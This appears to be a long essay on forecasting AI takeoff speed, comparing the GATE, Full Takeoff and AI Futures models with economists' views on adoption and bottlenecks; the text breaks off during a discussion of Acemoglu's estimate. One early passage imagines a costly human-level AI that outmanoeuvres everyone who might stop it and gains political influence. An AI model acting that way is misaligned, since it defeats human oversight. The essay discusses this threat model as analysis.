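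Experiments with GATE also suggest that growth forecasts from models with few frictions are too high. Potlogea and Ho call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. When they switched on the model's optional frictions for research spending, investor uncertainty and workers who can't change tasks, growth was only 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, but it still rose above 30% around full automation.

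Even a sound limit on economic growth might be of little use to people who worry about AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that output is a poor measure of what matters. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The abilities that bring this about may differ from those that make the economy grow, and may take effect sooner. Speeding up the world economy could require new products, new factories and AI that is cheaper than human workers, while one very capable system might be enough to gain political influence, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run.

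Kokotajlo draws a historical comparison with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really take off until around 1850. Christiano objected that things were already changing fast by 1700, since Britain's population had grown much faster over the previous two centuries than in the five centuries before that. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than world output, but he thought most of his argument still held.

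He also describes two imaginary cases in which output is misleading. In one, AI takes so many years to spread through the economy that much more advanced technology is ready by the time it does. Growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, even though people had plenty of warning from watching AI improve for years. In the other, a government builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. This is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's definition. But by then the AI has already outmanoeuvred everyone who might have stopped it.

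Davidson shares some of this concern. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he notes that signs of AI in the economy may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. Because physical equipment is a bottleneck, going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might not even double output. He therefore emphasizes capability more, where the case for treating his model as a bound is weaker.

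## What it means to call a model's output a conditional forecast

A takeoff model that gives no upper bound on speed might still give conditional forecasts, which is how Epoch AI describes GATE's results. A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely an outcome is, if stated conditions hold. The forecaster asserts the link between the conditions and the outcome, but doesn't claim that the conditions will hold.

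"Takeoff will probably last about three years" is a prediction, which turns out right or wrong whatever governments do. Adding "if no government restricts AI development" turns it into a conditional forecast. A scenario describes one way events could go, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, and needn't come with a probability. A thought experiment works out what would follow from an imagined situation, often one that nobody expects. Davidson's guess that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold comes from a thought experiment.

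To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction, a forecaster also needs to know how likely the conditions are and what happens if they fail:

P(short takeoff) = P(short | conditions hold) × P(conditions hold) + P(short | conditions fail) × P(conditions fail)

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a takeoff shorter than 2.9 years if its conditions hold, and there is a 40% chance that they hold. Then there is a 20% chance that the conditions hold and the takeoff is that short. The model doesn't cover the 60% of cases where the conditions fail, so the overall chance of such a short takeoff could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If the conditions have only a 1% chance of holding, the range is 0.5% to 99.5%, and the conditional forecast is almost no help in predicting what will happen.

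### A clear case: the US budget baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for the US Congress, publishes conditional forecasts every year. It projects federal spending, revenues and deficits over the next decade, assuming that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. The projections give Congress a neutral benchmark for measuring what a proposed law would do. Congress often changes tax and spending laws, and CBO says it doesn't intend the projections as predictions.

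CBO (2026) based its latest budget projections on the laws in place on January 14, 2026, and its economic forecast on trade policy as of November 20, 2025. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that follows fiscal policy, explains in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* that lawmakers modified the "current law" assumptions to make the benchmark more useful. The baseline therefore differs in several ways from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws.

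Apart from the condition, the projections reflect the agency's best judgement about things like economic growth and the cost of health programmes. Anyone can therefore check them against what happened, even after the law has changed. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (CBO 2026) adds the estimated effects of later laws to the agency's June 2024 projections and compares the result with actual outcomes. The adjusted revenue projection was $4.9 trillion, and actual revenue was $5.2 trillion. The 6% error was about average for the agency.

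Tariffs were harder to deal with. CBO's June 2024 projections included $76 billion in customs duties for 2025, but the government collected $195 billion, mostly because the administration raised tariffs from February 2025. CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions, but it still counts their effects as errors because it often can't separate them from other causes. For 2025 it also published a comparison without customs duties. Its January 2025 deficit projection was $101 billion too high with customs duties and $13 billion too low without them.

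This practice works because people can check, without looking at the deficit, whether the law changed, and the agency can usually estimate how much difference the change made. Takeoff models rarely meet either condition.

### GATE's conditions

Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the results don't represent its own forecasts and depend on assumptions about the model's equations and parameter values. GATE depends on many more assumptions than the budget baseline does. One is a rough estimate that training AI to do every task takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, although Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ plausible. GATE also assumes that AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms, and that there is an all-knowing social planner.

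With its default settings, the model gives world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. For comparison, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026) forecasts US growth of 1.8% in 2027, which already includes some productivity gain from wider use of AI.

The investment figure is even further from reality. Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and more than 100 times what Epoch AI estimates the world spent on AI computing capacity in 2024. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. Reaching full automation even slightly sooner is therefore worth a great deal.

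The $25 trillion is what the world should invest if GATE's assumptions are true, not a forecast of what investors will do. Epoch AI makes a similar point in the documentation, explaining that investment near the start of a simulation can look quite different from today's because the program searches for the best plan.

This defence makes the growth forecast harder to test, because that forecast depends on the investment. GATE calculates that if the world had invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and everything else in the model were true, growth would reach 23% in 2027. The world didn't invest that much, so growth of 3% in 2027 wouldn't show that the conditional forecast was wrong.

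*GATE* does suggest a shorter condition, which is that the planner's choices may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, apart from the benefits of research that companies can't charge for. Economists can study how competitive a market is without waiting to see how fast the economy grows. On this reading, actual investment in 2025 does count against the model, since investors in competitive markets who accepted its assumptions would have spent far more.

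Potlogea and Ho consider several reasons why actual investment in AI is lower than in the model. Switching on the model's optional frictions for research spending and investor uncertainty lowers the initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, worry about the cost of robots, or follow what everyone else is doing. Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

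A large gap between a model's predictions and investors' behaviour could mean that the model is wrong or that investors are. How much of the gap to attribute to each depends on how reliable the model had already proved, and GATE had no record of successful forecasts when Potlogea and Ho wrote.

### What a false condition leaves to learn

A conditional forecast can still show how a mechanism works after its condition has failed. For example, GATE's simulations show that growth can speed up long before AI can do every task, even when the remaining human tasks limit output. Someone who doubts this result has to identify which equation or parameter is wrong.

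Observations can also show that parts of the model are wrong. Epoch AI could follow CBO's practice by replacing the planner's early choices with the world's actual spending and then recalculating automation and growth. If the results were still far off, the remaining equations or parameters would be at fault. Some parameters can already be checked against researchers' measurements. The documentation's defaults, for example, have computation per dollar improving by 27.5% a year and software efficiency by 70% a year at the start of 2025.

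Some conditions may be difficult to meet. *GATE* cites research suggesting that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The default settings cap software efficiency gains at a factor of 10,000 and let extra computation at run time replace about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. Full automation, which requires 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, therefore still takes a training run of at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is within the range where the limit might apply. If no one can train a system that large, *GATE*'s default simulation is closer to a thought experiment than a forecast.

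### Three views of unrealistic assumptions

Every model leaves things out, and philosophers and economists have long argued about when this matters. In *Galilean Idealization*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin (1985) described a method that goes back to Galileo, who ignored air resistance and friction to find a simple law of motion. Later physicists could add the missing factors back one at a time. McMullin thought that if such corrections bring a model closer to measurements, that is evidence the model captured something real. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom first treated the nucleus as fixed. Letting it move slightly, as physics required, improved the match with the light that atoms emit.

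Takeoff modellers also restore missing factors step by step, as Davidson did when his estimate went from 8 years to 12 and then to 5. But nobody can check the estimate against a real takeoff after each step, so there is no evidence yet that 5 is closer to the truth than 8.

Potlogea and Ho also point out that the more bottlenecks they add because GATE's growth rates look too high, the more they may be forcing the model to give the answer they want. A physicist who adds air resistance to a model can measure its strength in separate experiments, but a friction that modellers adjust until growth looks believable has no such independent support. GATE's limit on how fast chip production can expand has some, because its timescale comes from records of real factories.

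The economist Milton Friedman took a more relaxed view of assumptions, arguing in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain. The formula for a fall in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped through air from a roof, but badly for a feather. By this standard, GATE's all-knowing planner would be acceptable if the model predicted investment and growth accurately.

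No takeoff model has a long enough record for that defence. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report listed the lack of validation among its weaknesses. The reviewer suggested running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, while noting that Davidson had probably chosen some parameters to fit that period. The reviewer also suggested picking out surprising predictions that people could test by about 2027. The review compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or computing, but considered it valuable as a baseline to compare with reality.

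In *Chameleons* (2014), Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, criticised models that rest on doubtful assumptions but whose conclusions people apply to the real economy. When someone questions the assumptions, a model's defenders reply that it is only a model, then go back to drawing practical conclusions from it once the challenge passes.

Epoch AI avoids the worst of this because it published its warnings along with the model. In the launch post for *GATE*, it advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description, not as precise predictions. But Potlogea and Ho use the simulations to argue that confident scepticism about explosive growth is hard to justify. That is a claim about the real world, so the model's assumptions are still open to question even if its outputs are called conditional.

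Potlogea and Ho defend the claim partly by pointing out that critics attack GATE from both sides, some for ignoring bottlenecks and others for ignoring AI that improves itself. But both groups could be right, and their objections needn't cancel out. Potlogea and Ho also stress that growth remains rapid under many different settings. This is better evidence, but it can't test assumptions that all the runs share, such as that enough computation will eventually automate the tasks in question.

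The AI Futures Model comes closer to the budget baseline. Its main stated condition is that there is no deliberate slowdown, and its builders choose the other inputs to match their own beliefs. They also changed their forecast when the model didn't fit the acceleration in research at Anthropic.

### Bridging premises

A model's calculations can be correct even if its conclusions about the world are false. Some critics of the Full Takeoff Model say its results apply to reality only with "bridging premises". These are claims about what the model's variables stand for, with reasons to think that those things interact as the equations assume.

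The main example starts from Davidson's best guesses that AI needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP of training to perform every cognitive task and 10³² to perform 20% of them. Suppose a forecaster then learns that the hardest tasks need a kind of training that takes more compute, and raises the first number to 10³⁹. The forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks, so the second number stays at 10³² and the effective FLOP gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven.

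In the model, this change makes AI reach 6% of tasks about two and a half years *earlier*. Since investors "wake up" at 6%, the extra money also arrives earlier. The cause is a line of code that spaces out all the levels of automation in proportion to the gap:

| Share of tasks | Training needed with a gap of 4 | Training needed with a gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ |
| 10% | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ |
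| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

The 5% level is always about 0.36 × *G* orders of magnitude below the 20% level, where *G* is the gap. Widening the gap by three orders of magnitude therefore cuts the training needed for the first 5% of tasks to about a twelfth. If the code instead ties the early levels to the 20% level alone, the wake-up does not move and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

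Davidson replies that the spacing of tasks above 20% is evidence about the spacing below it. If the harder tasks are bunched closely together, the easier ones probably are too. This inference is reasonable when the forecaster has learned something about tasks in general, such as that AI's abilities vary more from one task to another than people thought. It works less well when the forecaster has learned something about only the hardest tasks. The right adjustment therefore depends on why the forecaster changed the gap, and the model has no setting for that.

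The same problem affects Davidson's broader conclusion that, if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but makes full automation arrive earlier. This follows as long as nothing else changes. But a forecaster might expect a wide gap because many tasks are hard to hand over to AI, and the same obstacles could make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers. When the critics widened the gap, made substitution in research harder and removed the option of trading training computation for run-time computation, takeoff became slower and full automation came later.

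Even the definition of effective compute contains the bridging premise that a better algorithm gives the same advantage at any scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites a comparison between the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and the transformer, which most language models use. They performed equally well at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If the pattern continued, an LSTM would need about 10 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much at 10³⁶. A takeoff model that assumed a constant advantage would then greatly underestimate progress in algorithms. These figures extend a trend far beyond the data, so they are better evidence that the premise matters than that it is false.

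The modellers' best general reply is that every forecast, including an intuitive one, depends on premises like these. Because Davidson's code is public, critics could find the assumption about easy tasks, change it and measure the effect on takeoff, which nobody can do with an intuitive forecast. This is a good reason to use the model to work out where people disagree, but the premises behind the figure of 2.9 years still need separate support.

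## The charge that the models are biased towards speed

Bias is an expected error in one direction across a defined class of forecasts, so a forecaster can miss badly without being biased. Anyone who calls takeoff models biased has to say which forecasts they mean and why the errors should continue in the same direction. The class might be the median durations from takeoff models, or it might be much wider, such as all forecasts that treat a technology as being in use once it works. The charge could be true of only one of these classes.

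### Errors as ratios

The error in a predicted duration is best measured by dividing the actual duration by the predicted one. An error of two years is serious in a one-year forecast but minor in a 15-year one. Mistakes in a model's inputs also multiply the predicted duration by some factor, rather than adding a fixed number of years. In Davidson's simplest estimate, assuming twice the true speed halves the predicted duration, whether that turns 8 years into 4 or 2 years into 1.

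The average should count "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal and opposite errors, which logarithms do:

bias = average of log(actual duration / predicted duration)

Suppose a group predicts that three transitions will take three years each, and they actually take 1.5, 3 and 6 years. Two of the forecasts are wrong by a factor of two, but in opposite directions, so the bias is zero when errors are measured as ratios. (Measured by subtraction, the forecasts would be half a year too short on average.) If the transitions instead take 3, 6 and 12 years, the typical ratio of actual to predicted time is 2, so the group is biased towards speed by a factor of two.

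The ratio doesn't work for intervals that can be negative, such as the time from an economic effect to a dangerous capability. An average also doesn't work if some takeoffs never finish, as in at least a tenth of Davidson's simulations up to 2100, so the median ratio is safer in that case.

Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so this ratio can't be calculated for takeoff models. Critics have to argue from the record of similar forecasts about earlier technologies, or from the mechanisms that the models leave out. Davidson took the second approach when he lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays, in effect guessing a ratio of 1.3. Some economists add macroeconomic objections.

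### Whether an untested model can be biased

The critics who asked Davidson for bridging premises think this kind of correction is premature. They imagine someone who predicts how many meals a person will eat next week by multiplying the person's number of children by a random whole number between 0 and 10,000. The forecaster then discusses whether growing hunger would make the estimate too low, or poverty would make it too high. This discussion is pointless because the method has nothing to do with how people eat. The critics grant that Davidson's work is far more insightful than this, but they want reasons to think that a model roughly follows the real process before anyone asks which way its omissions bias the answer.

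Their example is less damaging than it looks. The random number averages 5,000, so the method usually predicts thousands of meals a week for any parent. Anyone who knows that people eat about three meals a day can see that the method is biased upwards for parents, without first showing that it is a good model. They need only independent knowledge of the answer. For takeoff, only the record of earlier technologies could provide anything like that, and the objection does not undermine that kind of evidence.

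The objection limits the argument from omitted mechanisms, because adding 30% to 2.9 years makes sense only if the 2.9 years contains some information. The Full Takeoff Model falls between the meal formula and a tested model. Historical data support its assumptions about chip prices, but its step from computation to automated tasks is mostly judgement. The objection also weakens both sides' arguments, since if the model has no connection with real takeoff, its omissions can't show that real takeoff will last longer than 2.9 years.

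Critics can avoid this problem by arguing directly about how long the real process takes, whatever any model implies.

### Products and adoption have their own speeds

The best-known argument of this type is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call this their median outcome and don't put probabilities on it. They also think people should keep AI under control and can choose to do so, which makes their forecast partly a recommendation and, to that extent, conditional too.

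Their first premise is that a technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference that shares the essay's title, gives an example and some limits for each stage:

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
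| Products | AI code editor | The last steps to a usable product; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that adaptation takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model leave this stage out almost entirely.

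The gap between capability and reliability helps explain why products lag behind models. An AI agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability increased by only five to ten percentage points.

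People took up chatbots quickly, which seems to contradict all this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These people didn't have to wait for a hospital or a law firm to buy a system. The group thinks that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious.

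In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but the effects depend on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

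Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on what the survey asks. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is so far from the other survey's 76% that the two can't have measured the same behaviour. "Used for clinical decisions" could mean one question a month or a question about every patient.

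Evidence from 2026 also shows a gap between ability and use. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) noted that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. In May, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reported US Census Bureau data showing AI implementation below 10% in most sectors. Low adoption doesn't rule out fast growth, though, and AI Frontiers considers it more informative to watch whether adoption speeds up in regulated sectors such as health care.

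Epoch AI also gives a reason to expect forecasts of job automation to be too early. Forecasters often reduce a job to a few visible tasks and predict when AI will manage those. Once it does, something else becomes the bottleneck. If AI can prepare a podcast's questions, for example, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions. People tend to discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so a list of tasks usually leaves some out. Davidson's final milestone covers every cognitive task, which in principle includes the hidden ones, but his estimate of the computation they need could still be too low if he had the visible ones in mind.

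### Organisations, safety and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that the later stages depend on institutions with good reasons to be slow. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it might be used. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes another of their examples, a tool that Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

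Some institutions change slowly even when delay is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology. They also argue that earlier waves of computing have already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up. The remaining parts are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints, so AI tends to improve steps that weren't causing the delay.

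The AI Futures Project regards the sepsis tool as outdated 2010s technology. Hospitals had to approve such a system, pay for it, connect it to their records and train the staff, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot. The group also cares less about hospitals than about AI companies, governments and the military. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

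AI may also speed up its own adoption by helping businesses comply with regulations and get through approval processes. AI Frontiers notes that electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20, but that neither steam nor electricity could help businesses in these ways.

How much this helps depends on what causes the delay. AI can write an application to a regulator in minutes, but it can't make patients respond to a drug any sooner. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to cut through red tape once they have superintelligence, which comes at the end of the period its takeoff model covers. That would be too late to help anyone adopt the weaker systems that come first, but it would shorten the delays for later systems, and so shorten impact takeoff.

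### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies can avoid most of these delays. They can use a new model for their own research before any customer or regulator has seen it, and their staff are unusually good at using AI. The AI Futures Project thinks concerns about slow adoption mostly don't apply to these companies. This is its strongest reply for capability takeoff, because better AI research leads directly to more capable AI. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests this process has already begun.

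Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is helping but doubts that it explains most of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training computation wasn't a major cause, but it didn't rule out faster growth in the computation available for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, experimental computation growing at twice its trend rate would alone speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

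Tadepalli also distrusts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which reached a factor of 12 in October 2026. Even a factor of seven would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to people working only about 1.3 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 already helps with research, so the comparison understates AI's total contribution.

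Software work has bottlenecks inside AI companies too. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, the whole job would go about 1.5 times as fast. A larger speedup would require AI to help with the other two-thirds.

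Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what happens inside a laboratory won't transform the economy by itself, so their case doesn't depend on AI companies being slow. Narayanan thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor, without immediately putting people out of work. But both accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

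### Learning from the world outside

Their third premise matters more for capability, because it concerns how AI learns. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle, in which better driving produced more realistic data and that data improved the driving. This took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let the cars attempt harder roads until the cars were safe enough on easier ones.

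Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable skills to be more like driving than chess. As Second Thoughts explains, much of what organisations know is secret or unwritten, so AI can't learn it from existing text. To go beyond what people already know in medicine or economics, it would need experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons. Each improvement in AI would then have to wait until people had widely used the previous version.

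The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Current AI takes longer because it learns less from each example, and the group sees no reason for this to stay true or for progress to stop at the human level. *Lab vs. Life* mentions another possible reply, that AI might develop general skills by mastering tasks such as programming and then need much less feedback elsewhere.

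Learning more from each example reduces the number of attempts AI needs, but not the time each attempt takes. If a skill requires 20 rounds of trial and error, each lasting six months and building on the last, learning it takes ten years. AI that learns ten times as much from each round needs only two rounds, which take one year. However much it learns from each round, it still needs at least six months unless it can learn the skill without real-world trials.

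So far, there is little sign that slow feedback is holding back measured progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence on three of four measures that progress has sped up relative to a steady trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. One of these measures combines mathematics benchmarks, and another is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This acceleration weakens the claim that capability forecasts are too fast. It is weaker evidence about work that can't be marked automatically, because Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer.

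### From AI research to every other field

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on how long it takes to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will exist by the end of 2027. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027, the group's adjusted median date, that would leave about ten months for this step.

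Tadepalli objects that the model treats TED-AI as just another milestone of AI research. Any evidence that AI is automating AI research therefore also brings the forecast for TED-AI forward. But people who expect slower progress usually dispute this link. They think the limit will be something outside the laboratory, such as how quickly developers can collect data in other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds about the step from automated AI research to TED-AI.

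An automated AI researcher can test a new training method on the company's own computers, but it might have to wait years for a small number of results, many of them confidential, to learn whether a tax lawyer's advice held up in court or a headteacher's reforms worked. Better algorithms could get more out of existing data, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data keeps up with algorithms fairly well. If that assumption is wrong, the model could predict the right date for a Superhuman AI Researcher but put TED-AI years too early. Takeoff, the interval between the two, would then be longer than the model predicts.

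Tadepalli's argument is about what METR's evidence can support, and he offers no evidence that data will be the limit. He finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to join the debate. Narayanan similarly separates the steps, arguing that self-improvement doesn't automatically lead to humanlike AI or superintelligence.

Some people who take fast takeoff seriously also allow for long delays after human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates the time from human-level AI to AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, 50% that it takes less than ten and 75% that it takes less than fifty. He expects a longer gap because new technology has normally required many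 people to tinker with existing technology first.

### Different biases for capability and impact

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's impact will be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they told readers not to treat this as support for their view.

Davidson's estimates suggest that the model's bias could be much larger for the actual use of AI than for capability takeoff. His 30% correction implies that the model is too fast by a factor of 1.3 for capability takeoff. He expects the change in actual use to take about ten years, so the model's 2.9 years would be too fast by a factor of about 3.5. If the change takes 20 years, closer to the couple of decades that Narayanan expects for the reorganisation of work, the factor is about seven, though Narayanan counts those decades from the present rather than from the 20% level.

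Impact takeoff takes longer because some sectors adapt much later than others. Long delays alone wouldn't lengthen it. If software companies need five years to reorganise around AI and hospitals need 25, the effects arrive over 20 years even if all the necessary capability appears at once. The charge of bias is therefore strongest for measures that cover the whole economy, including its most regulated parts. It is weaker for measures that depend on a few fast adopters, such as the armed forces, and weakest for capability, which AI companies can increase without waiting for other sectors to adapt.

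## Economic bottlenecks and the limits on growth

Many economists expect AI to raise output far more slowly than takeoff models imply. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year with the view of Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. Slow adoption explains part of the difference. But even if firms adopted AI quickly, many economists would expect growth well below 20% because of bottlenecks, which are scarce inputs or unautomated tasks that limit total output however abundant everything else becomes. A hospital that automated all its paperwork, for example, still couldn't treat many more patients with the same number of nurses.

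### How far the remaining tasks limit output

Economists often model bottlenecks with a constant-elasticity production function. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and *y* is the amount of each task that gets done. Total output is:

output = (average of *y*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) determines how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Tasks are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1 and complements when ρ is negative, in which case the scarce tasks matter most. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ) and is below 1 when ρ is negative.

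Workers start out spread evenly, with *y* equal to 1 for every task, so output is also 1. Then AI becomes able to do a share *x* of the tasks in unlimited amounts. With a negative ρ, *y*^ρ shrinks to zero as *y* grows, so the automated tasks add nothing to the average. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where *y* rises from 1 to 1/(1 − *x*). The average becomes (1 − *x*) × (1/(1 − *x*))^ρ, which simplifies to (1 − *x*)^(1 − ρ). Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives the most that output can reach:

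maximum output = (1 − *x*)^(1/ρ − 1)

Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ gives his upper limit of 1/(1 − *x*)³, which is eightfold when *x* is half of all tasks. GATE's default of −0.65 lowers this to about 5.8-fold. Some economists choose more negative values. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a ρ of −1 in a model built for Anthropic, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.3.

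| Share of tasks automated | Davidson (−0.5) | GATE (−0.65) | Korinek and colleagues (−1) | Jones and Tonetti (−2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 5.8 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 345 times | 100 times | 27 times |

If displaced workers can move to tasks that aren't automated, the limit never falls below Davidson's minimum of 1/(1 − *x*), however negative ρ gets. If they can't, the limit is only (1 − *x*)^(1/ρ). In that case, automating half of all tasks raises output at most fourfold with Davidson's value of ρ, and at most by about a third with Jones and Tonetti's.

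Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an even lower figure from an illustrative calculation by Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19%. The formula gives the same answer if workers can't move and ρ is −4, which is a much stronger bottleneck than any in the table.

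### From a limit on output to a growth rate

The formula limits how much output can rise, but annual growth also depends on how quickly automation happens. An eightfold rise in output means growth of about 52% a year if it takes five years, but about 7% if it takes 30. Under Jones and Tonetti's stronger bottleneck, automating half of all tasks over five years would still allow growth of 22% a year.

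Suppose machines take over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year. For small shares, the fastest growth the formula allows is roughly:

growth rate = share of remaining tasks automated each year × (1 − 1/ρ)

With Davidson's value of ρ, growth of 30% a year requires machines to halve the tasks still done by humans about every eight years, compared with about every four years with Jones and Tonetti's value. For growth of 10% a year, the halving times are about 22 and 10 years. Fast growth therefore requires automation to be roughly twice as fast with Jones and Tonetti's value as with Davidson's.

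That is small compared with the disagreement about how fast automation will happen. Even Jones and Tonetti's ρ would allow explosive growth if firms automated work as quickly as AI becomes able to do it in Davidson's five-year best-guess run, and if machines and buildings kept up. Most of the economists who expect slow growth also expect slower automation.

### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

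Acemoglu's best-known estimate doesn't depend on ρ. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cut in the cost of a task raises the whole economy's productivity by the size of the cut multiplied by the task's share of spending. The estimate covers ten years and has three main inputs:

- AI can affect about 20% of work tasks in the United States.
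- Companies can profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI cuts the cost of these tasks by about 15%. Early experiments suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs, but labour is only part of the total.

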